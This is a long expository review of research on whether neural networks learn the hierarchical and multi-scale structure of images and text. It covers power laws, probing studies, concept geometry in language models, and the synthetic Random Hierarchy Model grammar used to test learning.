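# Whether Neural Networks Learn the Hierarchical and Multi-Scale Structure of Natural Data, and How Synthetic Tasks Test It

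## What hierarchical and multi-scale structure are, and why synthetic data is needed to test for them

A deep neural network computes its output in a series of layers, each of which works on the numbers that the previous layer produced. Such networks can recognise objects in photographs and write fluent text. A common explanation is that images and sentences consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts, and that the network's layers come to match these levels. This nested organisation is called hierarchical structure. Multi-scale structure is a looser term for statistical regularities at many lengths or sizes, whatever their cause. A hierarchy can produce such regularities, but so can processes that contain no hierarchy, and some of the confusion in the subject comes from treating regularities at many scales as proof of a hierarchy.

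### Trees of parts

A picture of a person contains a face, a body and a background. The face contains ears, eyes, a nose and a mouth, each of which is a combination of edges. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) use this example in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* to introduce hierarchical structure. Sentences are also hierarchical. In "the dog chased the cat", "the cat" is a unit that joins "chased" to form a larger unit, which joins "the dog" to complete the sentence.

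A context-free grammar turns such trees into a procedure. It is a set of rules, each of which replaces one hidden symbol by a string of symbols, whatever surrounds it. Four rules are enough for a tiny piece of English:

- S → NP VP
- VP → chased NP
- NP → the dog
- NP → the cat

Here S stands for a sentence, NP for a noun phrase and VP for a verb phrase. Generation starts from S, which becomes NP VP, then NP chased NP, and ends when only words remain. A reader sees only the five words, so statisticians call the hidden symbols S, NP and VP latent variables. In this literature, "the dog" and "the cat" are synonyms because the same hidden symbol can produce either string. The rules apply regardless of context, so the choice of object cannot depend on the choice of subject, and the grammar yields four sentences, including "the dog chased the dog". A probabilistic context-free grammar also gives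 each rule a probability, and these probabilities determine how often each sentence occurs.

### Many scales without a tree

Photographs have a well-known multi-scale regularity. Their power spectrum, which measures how much brightness varies at each scale from coarse to fine, follows a power law, so no single size stands out. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) shows nearly the same spectrum for photographs of very different scenes.

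Multi-scale structure can arise without a tree of parts. In the "dead leaves" model, a computer drops flat shapes at random positions, and later ones cover earlier ones. *Exact feature probabilities in images with occlusion* (2010) reports that this model matches the power spectrum of natural images and the joint statistics of pairs of pixels. According to *Ideal Observer for Segmentation of Dead Leaves Images* (2025), the match holds for discs with evenly spread positions and radii r that occur in proportion to r⁻³. The discs are independent of one another, and none is part of anything larger. They don't have to be opaque, either. *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* describes simulations in which partly transparent discs with power-law sizes also gave a power-law spectrum, while opaque discs with other size distributions could fail to give one. Wavelet models, which a later section covers,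 also describe image structure across scales without a tree.

Text has a similar regularity. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured mutual information, the number of bits one symbol provides about another, at increasing separations. It fell roughly as a power law in English and French text, a Bach partita and human DNA. They proved that a Markov process, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, cannot produce this pattern, because its mutual information falls exponentially. A context-free grammar can produce it because its symbols are connected by a tree, and the dependence between two symbols shrinks by a constant factor with every step along the branches between them. If each symbol has s children and two symbols in the text have their nearest common ancestor ℓ levels up, the path between them has 2ℓ steps, while their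 separation r in the text is about s^ℓ. Dependence that falls as e^(−2λℓ), for some constant λ, therefore falls as r^(−2λ/ln s), which is a power law in r.

The derivation runs from trees to power laws. Later work on child speech, birdsong and the action sequences of chimpanzees ran it backwards, and took a power law as a sign of hidden hierarchy. Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, checked the assumptions on about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with annotated syntax trees, and again on English Wikipedia and a Japanese corpus. All of them failed:

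- Dependence between grammatical categories fell as a power law with distance in the tree, where the argument needs an exponential.
- Separation in the text grew as roughly the 0.72 power of tree distance in the newspaper corpus, where the argument again needs an exponential. English trees lean heavily to the right, so a long path through the tree may cover few words.
- The contents of two noun phrases remained dependent even with both labels held fixed, which a probabilistic context-free grammar rules out.

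Sentences have syntax trees and text shows power laws, but the trees of single sentences do not explain the power laws in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed. Nakaishi and colleagues leave open the possibility that a larger hierarchy of paragraphs and chapters explains them. They also point out that power laws can arise without a tree, as they do in physical systems near a phase transition.

### The curse of dimensionality

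The number of examples a network needs to learn from gives us a reason to expect some strong structure in images and text, hierarchical or otherwise. To train a network by gradient descent, engineers start from random parameters, measure the error on a set of training examples, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. The goal is accuracy on new inputs, and the sample complexity of a task is the number of training examples needed to reach a stated accuracy on them.

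If a task has no special structure, a learner can only judge a new input by nearby examples, and in high dimensions no examples are near. With P examples in d dimensions, the distance between neighbours shrinks only as P^(−1/d), so halving it in 50 dimensions takes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many examples. This is called the curse of dimensionality. Cagnetta and colleagues apply it to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with about 10⁷ images and an effective dimension near 50. A generic task of that dimension would need about e⁵⁰ examples, or 5 × 10²¹ (the paper gives 10²⁰). Networks learn to classify ImageNet with far fewer, so the task cannot be generic, and learnable data must be highly structured.

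Several structures could be responsible. Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), and Cagnetta and colleagues both review the candidates. One is that the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a curved surface within the space of all possible inputs. ImageNet's estimated manifold dimension of 50 is far below its number of pixels, but still too high. Another candidate is smoothness. If the function to be learned has k derivatives, the error falls as P^(−k/d), so k would have to grow in proportion to d, and there is no known reason to think it does. Kernel methods, which compare inputs by a fixed measure of similarity, can already exploit both manifolds and smoothness, yet deep networks clearly outperform them on many benchmarks.

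The answer might instead depend on a few relevant directions, meaning weighted sums of the inputs. A network with a single hidden layer can find these, so this assumption does not explain why depth helps. A better assumption for images is locality, where the answer is a sum of contributions from small patches and the number of training examples needed depends on the patch size. But a sum over patches cannot capture interactions between distant parts of an image. Hierarchy keeps the local combinations and repeats them level by level, so distant parts eventually interact.

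This argument by elimination is weak evidence about real images, because the list may be incomplete and its members may work together. Cagnetta and colleagues establish a firmer result with the Random Hierarchy Model, a random grammar with known hidden levels. Its data can violate the manifold, smoothness and few-directions assumptions at once, and deep networks still learn it from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the input length. Hierarchy can therefore be enough to escape the curse of dimensionality, but this result does not show whether hierarchy is what makes ImageNet learnable.

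### Expressing, learning and occurring in nature

The popular account conflates three questions that must be answered separately: whether a network can express a hierarchical function with a reasonable number of units, whether training finds that solution, and whether real data is hierarchical.

The oldest mathematical results concern expression. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied functions such as

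f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈))),

a binary tree in which every step combines just two quantities. To approximate a general function of n variables with k derivatives to accuracy ε, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/k) units. A deep network whose connections follow the tree needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/k) for a function of the tree kind. With eight variables, one derivative and an accuracy of 0.1, that is 100 million units against 700, up to constant factors. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the larger figure is a worst case over all smooth functions and not only those built on trees. Other theorems exhibit particular functions on which shallow networks fail. The best known is Matus Telgarsky's, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is careful about its reach: it neither shows that practical tasks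 have such structure nor that training will discover the compact solution.

Grammars are also difficult for a network to represent because sentences have no fixed length. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, note that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) with a fixed number of layers cannot recognise every context-free language. They prove that it can if, for an input of N symbols, it reruns some layers a number of times proportional to log N and has on the order of N⁶ blank symbols as working space. For a 100-word sentence, N⁶ is a trillion. If the grammar never allows two parses of the same string, about N³ blanks are enough, but the transformer needs more reruns. Trees of fixed depth, like those of the Random Hierarchy Model, avoid this difficulty.

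Compact layered solutions are also too common to explain why some tasks can be learned and others cannot. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity*, prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is a composition of a reasonable number of steps, each with only a few inputs. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some of these functions cannot be learned from examples by any efficient algorithm. Danhofer and colleagues themselves treat learning as the main open problem. *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (2026) argues that the existence of a compact solution does not explain how many examples are needed to learn a task either.

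Training can fail on hierarchical functions. Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, consider trees of non-linear functions applied to independent inputs. When a small share of the inputs is randomly redrawn, the correlation between the old and new outputs shrinks exponentially with the depth of the tree. Simple functions of the inputs then carry almost no information about the output, so gradient descent has little signal to follow. For a fully connected network trained with noisy gradient descent, the computation required grows exponentially with depth. It grows exponentially with the number of inputs when each step resembles parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), because no single input then gives any information about the result.

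All the positive results depend on giving the network some kind of hint. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), each training image is labeled with simple concepts, such as "curved line", as well as complex ones, such as "leaf". A network trained one layer at a time can then learn very deep hierarchies, though Daniely acknowledges that real datasets rarely label images so thoroughly. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) needs only the final label. Its proof requires that label to correlate with the low-level parts, so that the bottom layer can start learning before the layers above it. The proof also uses a network whose layout already matches the tree.

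Theorems about networks don't establish whether real data is hierarchical, and measuring this directly is difficult. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) note in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* that people often use hierarchy to explain learning but have rarely measured it quantitatively. One indirect approach is to examine a trained network's representations, which are the patterns of activity that an input produces in each layer. Researchers train a simple predictor, called a probe, to read a given property from a representation, such as which words form a phrase. A successful probe shows that the representation contains this information, but not that the network uses it. The approach also assumes that the linguist's or annotator's tree is the right one to look for.

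### What a synthetic task adds

An artificial grammar removes that last uncertainty. The experimenter wrote the rules, so the hidden symbol behind every visible token is known, and a probe's predictions can be checked against it. Unlike with English, the experimenter can also change one property at a time, such as the depth of the tree or the number of synonyms per symbol, and measure how the sample complexity changes.

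Synthetic data also lets researchers compute the best possible performance. For data from the Random Hierarchy Model, an algorithm called belief propagation passes messages along the branches of the tree and computes the exact probability of every hidden symbol, even when noise has erased some of the visible tokens. Sclocchi and colleagues use it in place of a perfectly trained network. If a real network does worse, the cause is the network or its training. With photographs or prose, a wrong prediction might equally mean that the input did not contain the answer.

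A network that learns an artificial grammar can recover hidden levels from data of that kind, under that training procedure, but its success does not show that the grammar describes natural data. Nakaishi and colleagues argue that because real syntax trees depart from context-free statistics, a model's ability to learn context-free grammars does not explain its ability to learn natural syntax. They acknowledge that some studies use grammars to represent structure more abstract than syntax. Those studies still need a measurement on real text or images whose result would differ if the hierarchy were absent.

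## What networks trained on real images and text represent

Researchers have looked for two kinds of hierarchy inside trained networks. One is the tree of parts, in which edges form eyes and eyes form faces, or words form phrases. The other is a taxonomy, which sorts whole things into kinds, such as owls into birds and birds into animals. A network could represent the taxonomy perfectly without representing any parts, yet claims that networks "represent hierarchy" often rest on evidence about the taxonomy.

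### Edges, textures and objects

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) did much to establish the familiar picture of vision networks, in which later layers respond to more complex features. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and the outputs of one filter form a channel. Zeiler and Fergus studied a network with five convolutional layers that classified ImageNet photographs. For each channel, they found the images that activated it most strongly and traced the activation back to the pixels responsible. Channels in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those in the fourth to parts such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects in varying poses.

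These pictures fit a hierarchy of parts, but some of the progression comes from the architecture. Each layer combines outputs from neighbouring positions, so a channel in a late layer depends on a larger patch of the image, and only a large patch can contain a dog's face. The pictures also don't show that a channel for faces gets its input from channels for eyes and noses. Showing that requires examining the connections, as Chris Olah and colleagues did in *Zoom In* (2020). They found some such cases, including a car detector that combines windows above with wheels below.

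The progression from edges to objects can emerge with little training. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) built an 11-layer network whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, which respond to edges at various orientations. The only learned step in each layer mixes the channels and compresses them onto their principal components. The first principal component is the direction along which activity varies most across photographs, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to all those before it. Passi and colleagues computed these components one layer at a time from the correlations between channels, without labels or backpropagation. Early channels still became selective for edges and colours, and later ones for textures, shapes and objects.

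To test whether people could interpret the late features, the researchers showed participants a group of images that all activated a channel strongly, or all weakly, and asked which of two further groups matched it. Guessing gives 50%. Participants chose correctly 87% of the time for the network that had processed 10,000 unlabelled images, 96% for a conventional network trained on all of ImageNet, and 68% for an untrained copy of the architecture. When the researchers computed principal components only for the last layer and left the others random, accuracy was 60%, so repeating the computation at each layer matters. Photographs may well contain a tree of parts that the procedure picks up, but the progression from edges to objects is weak evidence of such a tree, because the procedure never refers to parts and compressing whatever varies most is enough to produce that progression.

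### Image classes grouped by kind

Vision networks also arrange whole images by taxonomy. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) compared the positions of image classes in a network's representation with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Classes in the same WordNet category lay close together, and living things separated cleanly from everything else. Horses, salmon, eagles, lizards and mushrooms fell on the same side despite looking very different, as did coral reefs, which WordNet does not count as living. One possible explanation is that photographs of all these things tend to have natural backgrounds, so the grouping may partly reflect scenery.

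In *Hierarchical Nucleation in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Diego Doimo and colleagues tracked how several ImageNet classifiers group images from layer to layer. In the early layers, the images formed a single cloud. In later layers, dense clusters appeared for broad groups of related classes, then split into narrower ones. Clusters for single classes formed abruptly, and only near the output. ImageNet's labels are a flat list that doesn't mark two dog breeds as related, so the networks must have learned the broad groups from the images. This is good evidence that the networks learned a taxonomy, but it doesn't show whether they decompose a dog into parts.

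### Reading parse trees from hidden states

Researchers can test for a tree of parts more directly in text, because linguists have annotated the syntax of many sentences. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (John Hewitt and Christopher Manning, 2019) introduced the best-known method. It uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased the cat", both nouns depend on "chased", and each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. It is one for "dog" and "chased", two for "dog" and "cat", and four for the two occurrences of "the". Although "chased" and the second "the" are next to each other in the text, they are two links apart in the tree.

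At each layer, a language model has a list of numbers hᵢ, the hidden state, for every word i. The structural probe is a single matrix B, which Hewitt and Manning fitted to annotated sentences so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ tree distance between words i and j.

Squared distances can match a tree exactly. If each link is a step of length one, perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. For a new sentence, the method measures the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the shortest total length. With BERT, a language model from 2018, this recovered about 80% of the annotators' links. The same probe recovered about 60% on a network with random recurrent weights, and joining each word to the next one recovers about half.

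A probe has its own parameters, so it can score well by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Percy Liang measured this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can predict only by memorisation. A probe with a hidden layer scored about 97% on parts of speech but also more than 90% on the random labels. A linear probe did equally well on parts of speech but reached only about 70% on the random labels, so its success is much better evidence about the hidden states. The structural probe is also linear, so its results are less likely to come from memorisation than those of a probe with a hidden layer.

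The distance between two words' representations can show that the words are linked, but not how. Pablo Diego-Simón and colleagues, in *A Polar Coordinate System Represents Syntax in Large Language Models* (2024), found that the direction from one representation to the other indicates the type of link, such as subject or object. Their method works best in the intermediate layers.

These results are the strongest evidence that networks trained on real text represent something like a tree of parts. But they rely on the tree that linguists chose to annotate, a limitation that tests with artificial grammars avoid.

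### Concept hierarchies as perpendicular directions

Most recent work on language models studies the taxonomy. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, describe precisely how a model might represent it. At its last layer, a language model has a vector ℓ for the text so far and a fixed vector g(y), the unembedding, for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)). A concept such as "animal" should correspond to a vector that, when added to ℓ, makes animal words more likely.

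Park and colleagues require this change to be clean. Adding the "animal" vector should raise the probability of "dog" and "owl" without altering the odds of one against the other. The addition multiplies those odds by exp(ℓ_animal · (g(dog) − g(owl))), which leaves them unchanged only if ℓ_animal is perpendicular to the difference between the two word vectors. Applying this requirement at every level, they prove that

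ℓ_animal ⊥ (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal).

The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that specifies the kind of animal. In two dimensions, "animal" might be (2, 0), "bird" (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1). All three share the first coordinate, and the second separates birds from mammals. A narrower concept such as "owl" would need a third coordinate.

The main experiments used Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google with 2,048-dimensional word vectors. Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They whitened the word vectors, rescaling the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction. Then, for each concept, they searched for a vector on which its words have large and nearly equal projections. Vectors fitted to 70% of a concept's words also picked out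 the other 30%, but not when the researchers shuffled the word vectors.

On average, steering worked as the theory predicts. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1, a factor of nearly 170 in the odds, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, however, so the odds for an individual pair of words could easily shift by a factor of three. The experiment is also not a fully independent test of the geometry, because at the last layer the change in log-odds is just the dot product of the added direction with the difference between two word vectors, regardless of the text.

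*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) designs a vision model around this geometry, so that narrower concepts cluster around a broader one and differ from it in perpendicular directions.

### Whether made-up categories pass the same test

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the perpendicular pattern appears almost everywhere. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and whitening brings word vectors even closer to perpendicular. The paper reports similar plots for emotions, categories of unrelated objects and even untrained word vectors.

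Its simplest example has six letters in six dimensions, where whitening can make all the letters' vectors exactly perpendicular. The letters a, b and c form the category "blegg", and a alone forms the category "lant". Each letter's vector has length one, and each category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. The dot product of "blegg" and "lant" is then 1/3, as is the squared length of "blegg", so "blegg" is perpendicular to the difference between "lant" and "blegg", as the theorem requires. This holds even though both categories are nonsense, because it depends only on one set containing the other.

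Park replied that the critique's plot of joy and sadness had left out the vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between "sadness" and the difference between "sadness" and "joy" was 0.68, whereas perpendicular vectors have a cosine of zero. He agreed that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and the revised version added two. One gives each concept a random parent. If the concept and parent vectors are unrelated and equally long, their difference has a cosine of about −0.7 with the parent, so high dimension alone does not produce the predicted zero. For the other baseline, Park and colleagues shuffled the word vectors and estimated parent and child from separately chosen 70% samples, so that one sample no longer contained the other. The cosine for the shuffled vectors moved to around −0.2, well beyond the chance variation of about 0.02 in 2,048 dimensions, while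 the cosine for the real vectors stayed near zero.

The baselines answer the objection for parent and child concepts. Ma and Wolfinger (2026) overlook this answer when they cite the critique, in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, as showing that the structure arises trivially. The critique remains convincing about a second claim, that sibling concepts form the corners of a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle to more dimensions), because nearly any small set of points in a high-dimensional space does so.

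### How word counts can produce the taxonomy

The baselines show that the geometry reflects the meanings of words, but not why it arises. Park and colleagues derived it from how a concept vector should behave when used for steering. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive it from how often words appear near each other, without any requirement about steering.

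They counted pairs of nouns within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. If Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the pair and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the probabilities of the separate words, their measure of association is

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The co-occurrence score M is 0 for two words that appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 for words that appear together three times as often as that, and never more than 2. Averaged over many pairs, M falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of steps between two words in WordNet. The fitted curve is 1.967e^(−1.235d), which gives about 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three.

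The theory replaces each entry of M with its average at that distance and predicts the resulting word vectors. Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors from text, approximately factorises a matrix like M, so that the dot product of two word vectors approximates the association between the words. The main axes of the resulting cloud of vectors, which Nava and Wyart call principal components, are the eigenvectors of M. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every word, and multiplying it by M scales all those numbers by the same factor. This factor, the eigenvalue, gives the variance along that axis.

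In an example tree of seven words, "organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal". A pattern that contrasts plants with animals is positive on the three plant words, negative on the three animal words and zero on "organism". Multiplying by M replaces the value at each word with a sum over all the words, weighted by association. At "flower", the value stays positive because the plant words are zero, one and two steps away and outweigh the animal words, which are three or four steps away. At "organism", the plant and animal words are equally distant, so their contributions cancel. The pattern therefore keeps its signs after the multiplication, and with the right values at each level it is an eigenvector of M.

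The same argument gives a pattern that contrasts "bird" with "fish" and is zero elsewhere, and another that contrasts "flower" with "tree". Broad splits have larger eigenvalues because more words reinforce one another. For these seven words, the fitted curve gives the following leading eigenvalues:

| Component | What it separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: all seven words have the same sign | 3.5 |
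| 2 | Plants from animals | 2.7 |
| 3 and 4 | Birds from fish, and flowers from trees | 1.8 each |

If the tree has another level of words, later components separate finer pairs such as "daisy" and "poppy". Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for any regular tree in which association is positive and falls with distance, whether or not it falls exponentially. Components 3 and 4 have equal eigenvalues, so they are not uniquely determined, and real data may show mixtures of the two splits.

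To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled complete binary trees of depth 3, each with 15 words, from WordNet. Only 21 starting concepts had enough descendants, and each supplied up to 5,000 trees. For every tree, they measured the overlap between the space spanned by the first k predicted components and the space spanned by the first k measured ones. The overlap is 1 for identical spaces and averages k/15 for a random one. They tested word2vec-style vectors, which they computed directly from the Wikipedia counts, and Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Both matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels. Both also matched it better than a stricter control, which kept the same 15 vectors but reassigned them to different places in the tree. For trees of depth 2, 144 starting concepts had enough descendants, and most of them also matched the prediction better than this control.

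In the most telling experiment, Nava and Wyart repeated Park and colleagues' test without a language model. They built artificial word vectors using only the fitted curve and the WordNet distances, then estimated concept vectors from them by the same procedure. The difference between the child and parent vectors was again nearly perpendicular to the parent vector, though with more scatter than in Gemma, and random parents again gave clearly different values. The right angles are only approximate even in these noiseless vectors, whereas Park and colleagues predict exact right angles in principle and treat deviations as imperfections.

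The geometry is real, since it disappears when the labels are shuffled, but pairwise counts are enough to produce it. Finding it in a language model therefore does not show that the model has a mechanism specific to hierarchy. The taxonomy is still present in the data. People tend to write about related things together, so the counts fall with distance in WordNet, and any method that compresses the counts will inherit that pattern.

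Nava and Wyart conclude that the organisation may be useful for a model's function "but is not driven by it". This goes beyond their evidence, which shows that counts are enough to produce the organisation, but not that they are its only cause in a transformer. They acknowledge that their theory does not cover how transformers train. Their tests also leave out ambiguous words, and where a WordNet concept has several parents, they kept only one to obtain a tree. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes a geometry without this restriction, in which a concept is the region where several attributes hold at once, such as having feathers and laying eggs, and can belong to several broader concepts.

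### Intermediate layers and whole names

Unembeddings are fixed vectors for single vocabulary items, but a language model does most of its processing in earlier layers, which represent words in context. When Nava and Wyart repeated their test on the middle layers of Gemma 2B and a small Llama model, the match with the predicted components stayed above the controls but was much weaker. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, found a link between co-occurrence and geometry with a different method, sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's activity down into a large set of directions, few of them active at once. Directions that tend to be active together also lie close together, far more than expected by chance.

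In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied how intermediate layers represent names, including those that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". Their data covered locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each domain and each level of its hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the representation of a child, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction that its children should share, so the method can handle parents that were absent from the training data. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

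In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the correct parent for 52% of research topics, 68% of locations and 93% of organisations. These figures only include facts the model had already got right in a multiple-choice test. The relevant information occupied roughly 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. Each domain had its own subspace, but the arrangement within each subspace was similar across domains.

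Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the models use these directions. They subtracted the direction for one parent from a name's hidden states, added the direction for another, and checked whether the second parent became the more probable continuation. With Llama 3.1 8B, this worked for 67% of locations and 35% of research topics. The edit made the model predict that Hank Aaron was a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it failed to make the model predict that LeBron James was a tennis player. Success rates varied widely between models, and Qwen3 14B's was 12% on organisms.

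These edits change the model's output, so they provide evidence that a probe cannot, but they don't establish a mechanism specific to hierarchy. Earlier work used the same kind of map for relations in general, such as linking Miles Davis to the trumpet, and a model could store "Cairo is in Egypt" and "Egypt is in Africa" as two separate facts of that kind. The structure could also come from how often words appear together, since "Cairo" presumably appears near "Egypt" more often than near "India". Nava and Wyart's theory has not been extended to names in context, so nobody yet knows how much of the structure these co-occurrences explain.

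## The Random Hierarchy Model, a random grammar with known hidden levels

In the Random Hierarchy Model (RHM), a computer program draws the grammar's rules at random before it generates any data, so no one has to annotate the trees by hand. Cagnetta and colleagues designed it as a classification task in which the grammar turns a class label into a string of tokens and a network has to recover the label from the string.

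### From a class label to a string

The grammar has L + 1 levels. The top level has n_c symbols, one per class, and every other level has its own vocabulary of v symbols. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) numbers the levels from 0 at the visible tokens to L at the root, while Cagnetta and colleagues start at 1.

To make the rules, the program considers all v^s strings of s symbols that a level's vocabulary allows. It deals m of them at random to each symbol on the level above and never deals the same string twice. The rules then stay fixed, and every datum comes from the same procedure:

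1. Pick a class, each with equal probability.
2. Replace it with one of its m strings, each equally likely. This gives s symbols on level L − 1.
3. Replace each of those symbols with one of its own m strings, independently of the others, and continue down to level 0.

After L rounds the string has d = s^L tokens. The program assigns the rules at random, and each time it expands a symbol, it picks one of that symbol's m strings at random.

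A small grammar with L = 2, s = 2 and v = m = n_c = 2 can be worked by hand. Its classes are A and B, its hidden symbols are a and b, and its visible tokens are x and y:

- A → aa or bb
- B → ab or ba
- a → xx or yy
- b → xy or yx

Suppose the class is B and the program picks ab. It then picks yy for a and xy for b, which gives the string yyxy. The strings yy and xx are synonyms, since a can produce either. Replacing yy with xx gives xxxy, which still belongs to B. Synonyms also exist one level up, where B can produce either ab or ba.

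We can recover the label of yyxy by cutting it into yy and xy. Only a produces yy and only b produces xy, so the hidden string is ab. Only B produces ab, so the label is B. In general, the label of a four-token string is g₂(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₁(x₃, x₄)), where g₁ and g₂ map a pair to its parent. This is a tree of functions like the one Poggio and colleagues studied, except that all positions on a level share the same function.

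### How many strings the grammar allows

Each replacement is a choice among m strings, and a tree contains 1 + s + s² + … + s^(L−1) = (d − 1)/(s − 1) replacements. Because no two symbols share a string, different choices always lead to different data. The grammar can therefore produce

n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1))

different strings. For the small grammar this is 2 × 2³ = 16, which is every possible string of four tokens. With eight classes, eight symbols per level, eight rules per symbol and s = 2, three levels give about 17 million strings of eight tokens. Four levels give about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ strings of 16 tokens, far too many for a training set to cover.

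The ban on shared strings limits m. The v symbols on one level must produce mv different strings of lower-level symbols, and only v^s such strings exist, so m can be at most v^(s−1). The ratio m/v^(s−1), usually written f, is the fraction of possible s-symbol strings that the grammar allows at each level. This restriction compounds over the whole tree. If n_c = v, the grammatical fraction of all d-token strings is f raised to the power (d − 1)/(s − 1). With s = 2 and f = 1/2, one string in 128 is grammatical for three levels and one in 32,768 for four.

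When f = 1 and n_c = v, every string is grammatical and equally likely. Without labels, the data look like random tokens, and the hierarchy exists only in the relation between strings and labels. Korchinski and colleagues point out that a network trained without labels therefore cannot learn the rules. Experiments on unlabelled data need f < 1, so that the network can learn the grammar from the missing strings and the correlations between tokens.

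### Why the rules are random

Drawing the rules at random lets researchers study a typical grammar instead of one designed to be easy or hard. It also makes some tokens occur more often under one parent than under another, and most of the theory depends on this unevenness. The table shows two ways to assign nine pairs of tokens to three parents.

| Parent | An uneven deal | A balanced deal |
|---|---|---|
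| 1 | xx, xy, zx | xx, yy, zz |
| 2 | xz, yx, yy | xy, yz, zx |
| 3 | yz, zy, zz | xz, yx, zy |

Under the uneven deal, a pair that starts with x comes from parent 1 with probability 2/3, from parent 2 with probability 1/3, and never from parent 3, so a learner that sees only x can partly infer the parent. Under the balanced deal, x starts exactly one pair for each parent and alone gives no information about which parent produced the pair.

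Larger vocabularies behave similarly. With v = m = 8 and s = 2, each parent has eight pairs, and a given token starts one of them on average. When pairs are assigned to parents at random, the token starts none of a given parent's pairs about 32% of the time, exactly one 42%, and two or more 26%.

These clues extend to the class label, though they weaken with depth. Each extra level averages over m more choices, and Cagnetta and colleagues calculate that this shrinks the relative differences between classes by a factor of about √m. Within each class, however, synonyms have exactly the same frequency, because nothing else in the tree depends on which string replaced a symbol. A learner can therefore find synonyms by counting how often each string occurs under each class, and trained networks rely on this signal.

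### Removing the correlations

To test whether correlations between single patches and the label matter, researchers can choose the grammar's rules so that every string of s tokens occurs equally often under each class in each position. No single patch of the input then helps predict the label. The depth, the number of synonyms and the bottom-up method for finding the label are unchanged. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, calls the result the Homogeneous Features Model, and Cagnetta and colleagues call it the uncorrelated RHM.

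The hand-worked grammar is of this kind. The symbol a always produces an even number of y's and b an odd number, so classifying a string is the parity problem: it belongs to B exactly when it contains an odd number of y's. Someone who knows only three of the four tokens can still only guess the class. Deep networks fail on larger versions of this variant even when their architecture matches the tree, so a hierarchy alone does not make a task learnable.

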